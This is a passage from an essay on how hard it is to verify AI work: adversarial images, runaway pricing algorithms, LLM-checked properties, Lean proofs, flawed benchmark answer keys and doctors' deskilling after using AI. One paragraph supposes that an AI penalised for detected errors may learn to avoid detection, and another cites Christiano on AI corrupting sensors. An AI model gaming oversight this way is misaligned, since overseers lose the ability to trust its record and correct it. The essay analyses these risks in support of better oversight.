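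A tool with an excellent record may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Its results on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness. An explanation of how a tool works can show in advance where it will fail. In the earlier example, an oracle became inaccurate after a river changed course. If the rulers had understood that its priests relied on their knowledge of the river, they would have known to test it again.

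Separate systems can also affect one another in ways that nobody planned. In 2011 the cheapest copy of an unremarkable biology book on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. One seller kept setting its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, and the rival kept setting its own at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each round multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268

At that rate, a $40 book reaches $1.7 million in about 45 rounds. A biologist worked out the cause with simple arithmetic because both rules were simple. Doing this with opaque systems would be much harder, and there would be many more combinations to consider, since ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

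Zittrain also worries that companies, which hold much of the data, may be satisfied with answers and never look for explanations, while academics who want to look for them have no access to the data. He proposes keeping a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and depositing important data and algorithms with universities. Researchers could then at least see which answers to try to explain first, since an unexplained medical prediction matters more than an unexplained pizza recipe.

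### When failures cost money

Optimists expect people to correct AI failures because failures are expensive. Car makers test their designs, and if a fault causes accidents anyway, they recall the cars and change the design. Even in Christiano's second story, people lose money to fraudulent AI advisers and then fix the problem.

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as websites that manipulate users into clicking. He therefore expected people to end up with either good control of AI or almost none, rather than go through a long decline. Christiano agreed that many failures would give some warning. He wrote that most ways of corrupting a sensor have intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognise.

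These arguments are strongest for failures that somebody can see. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors a year, of which 90 come to light and ten do not. If its makers prevent nine-tenths of the errors they learn about, only 19 remain, and everyone is much safer. But the share of errors that come to light has fallen from 90 per cent to less than half, so the record of known errors is less informative than it was before the system improved. If the makers also train the system by penalising the errors they find, it may learn to avoid errors or to avoid detection, and the number of reported errors would fall either way.

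The losses also have to fall on someone who can act on them. Horizon's errors cost a great deal of money for years, but sub-postmasters paid much of it, and they could not repair or replace the software.

### Splitting a judgement into smaller checks

In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a list of properties verified by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Such a list could make checking easier by showing, for example, that a legal memo's citations are accurate or that a tax return satisfies each relevant rule. Programmers already test code automatically, and mathematicians use a program called Lean to check proofs. Cunningham therefore advises people to ask an AI system for both an answer and a way to verify it.

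He sketches a model of why this might matter. Someone has n ideas whose values he does not know, and has to pay a cost c to find out what each is worth. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best strategy is to keep checking until an idea turns out to be worth at least

σ = 1 − √(2c)

and the expected gain, after paying for the checks, is

V = σ − σⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)

If the most valuable idea possible is worth £100, the formula gives:

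| Cost of each check | Expected gain with one idea | Expected gain with ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| £32 | £18 | £20 |
| £2 | £48 | £79 |

Nine more ideas add only about £2 when checks are expensive, but about £31 when checks are cheap. An AI system that produces many ideas is thus worth far more to someone who can check them cheaply.

In a second model, AI could make quality harder to judge because a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. Suppose a good report scores 8 for quality and 6 for polish, and a poor one scores 3 and 2. The totals are 14 and 5, nine points apart. If AI raises the polish of both to 10, the totals are 18 and 13, only five points apart, and a hurried reader is more likely to confuse them. Readers might then rely more on the author's reputation. Cunningham expects them to rely on it less if AI also lets them assess quality directly, because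 an unknown author could then prove that their work is good.

He calls these models "very hasty", and offers a prediction rather than evidence. A long checklist also creates more chances for error. If each of ten checks is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time. More importantly, every item can be correct while the document as a whole is bad. The apartment block in *Slopworld* could have passed every check on a list that did not mention a boiler room.

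Cunningham distinguishes properties that depend on human judgement, such as whether a joke is funny, from properties that depend on the outside world, such as whether a treatment works. He expects reputation to remain important for the second kind. An LLM can check that a medical paper is consistent and cites its sources correctly, but somebody still has to give patients the drug to find out whether it helps them.

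### Why more code may not mean more software

Software is the best place to look for a gap between producing work and checking it, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. If AI lets programmers write three times as much code but they release only one and a half times as much software, they are writing twice as much code per release.

One explanation, from Cunningham's model, is that people can now write code faster than they can review it. In METR's first trial, developers using AI spent part of their time reviewing its work. But each release might contain more improvements than before, or programmers might be writing small tools for themselves that they never release. Some of the remaining work, such as deciding what to build, may not have become faster.

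The volume of work that AI produces is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. But a gap like this would not by itself show that the extra code was faulty, or that faults were accumulating unnoticed, as Catalini and colleagues fear. A society could waste a lot of code and lose little if the code is cheap to produce and nobody depends on it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty if an AI system supplies its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which the theorem and every step of the argument must be written out. Lean then checks that each step follows from the ones before. The check works the same way whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

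A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because an AI system could prove a slightly different one, perhaps with an extra assumption that makes it easy. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so checking it takes much less work than checking the whole argument. Formal proofs are about as close as AI work comes to the factors of 8,051, which are easier to check than to find.

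Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are much harder to check, because specialists have to read them. If an AI system produced 300 such proofs and each took a specialist one month to check, the work would take 25 years of specialist time, and few people may be qualified to judge any particular proof. Another AI system can look for mistakes, with the limitations already described. Mathematicians who build on unchecked proofs risk having to withdraw their own results.

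Mathematics therefore supports Christiano's view where a result comes with the right evidence, and it shows how much depends on having that evidence. Few other fields can produce it. No formal language can express whether a school is good or a treaty is wise, and Lean can check a calculation about a bridge but not whether the calculation describes the real bridge.

### Errors in the answer key

People often judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. The answers, or the tests that check them, can be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, AI systems try to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests determine whether they succeeded. The benchmark is called "Verified" because programmers had screened the problems and tried to remove unfair ones.

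In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 of the problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16 per cent of the full set of 500, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored well below 100. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because the faulty tests would have lowered scores and this exposure would have raised them, readers cannot tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

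The research organisation Epoch AI has also acknowledged some errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians had written them specifically so that a computer could check the answers.

Errors in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong. If an AI system gets half the problems wrong, nearly all of its disagreements with the key come from its own errors. If it gets only 1 per cent wrong, about 84 per cent of the disagreements come from errors in the key. An examiner who always trusts the key would then penalise the system mostly for correct answers, and training the system on the same key would teach it the key's errors.

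Both cases show that people can find such errors when they look, which supports the optimists. But both benchmarks are small sets of problems that people deliberately made checkable. OpenAI's figures do not apply to the tests that hospitals or banks use to choose an AI system, and those tests may be no better.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that AI may also weaken the human skills and institutions that would have caught its errors. It cites experiments in which people often accepted wrong recommendations from AI, and in which explanations did not reliably help them decide when to trust it. It does not estimate how common the problem is in practice.

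A Polish study provides some of the first evidence from professionals at work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four centres where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, the doctors used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

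In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole difference, then in about one in 17 of these later patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

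AI may not have caused the whole drop in adenoma detection, because other things changed between the two periods the study compared. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI did not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study did not include similar centres that never adopted AI for comparison.

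Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced, and three months is a short time. The study cannot show whether the decline would have continued, whether practice would reverse it, or what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start. It also covers only one visual skill. A profession might reasonably give up a skill that a machine performs better, as navigators have largely stopped navigating by the stars, provided the machine is reliable and someone can still check it.

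The researchers could look for a decline only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI. Laboratories can test the growths that doctors remove, but not the ones they miss. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no comparable figures, and might not learn how well its doctors worked without AI until the system failed.
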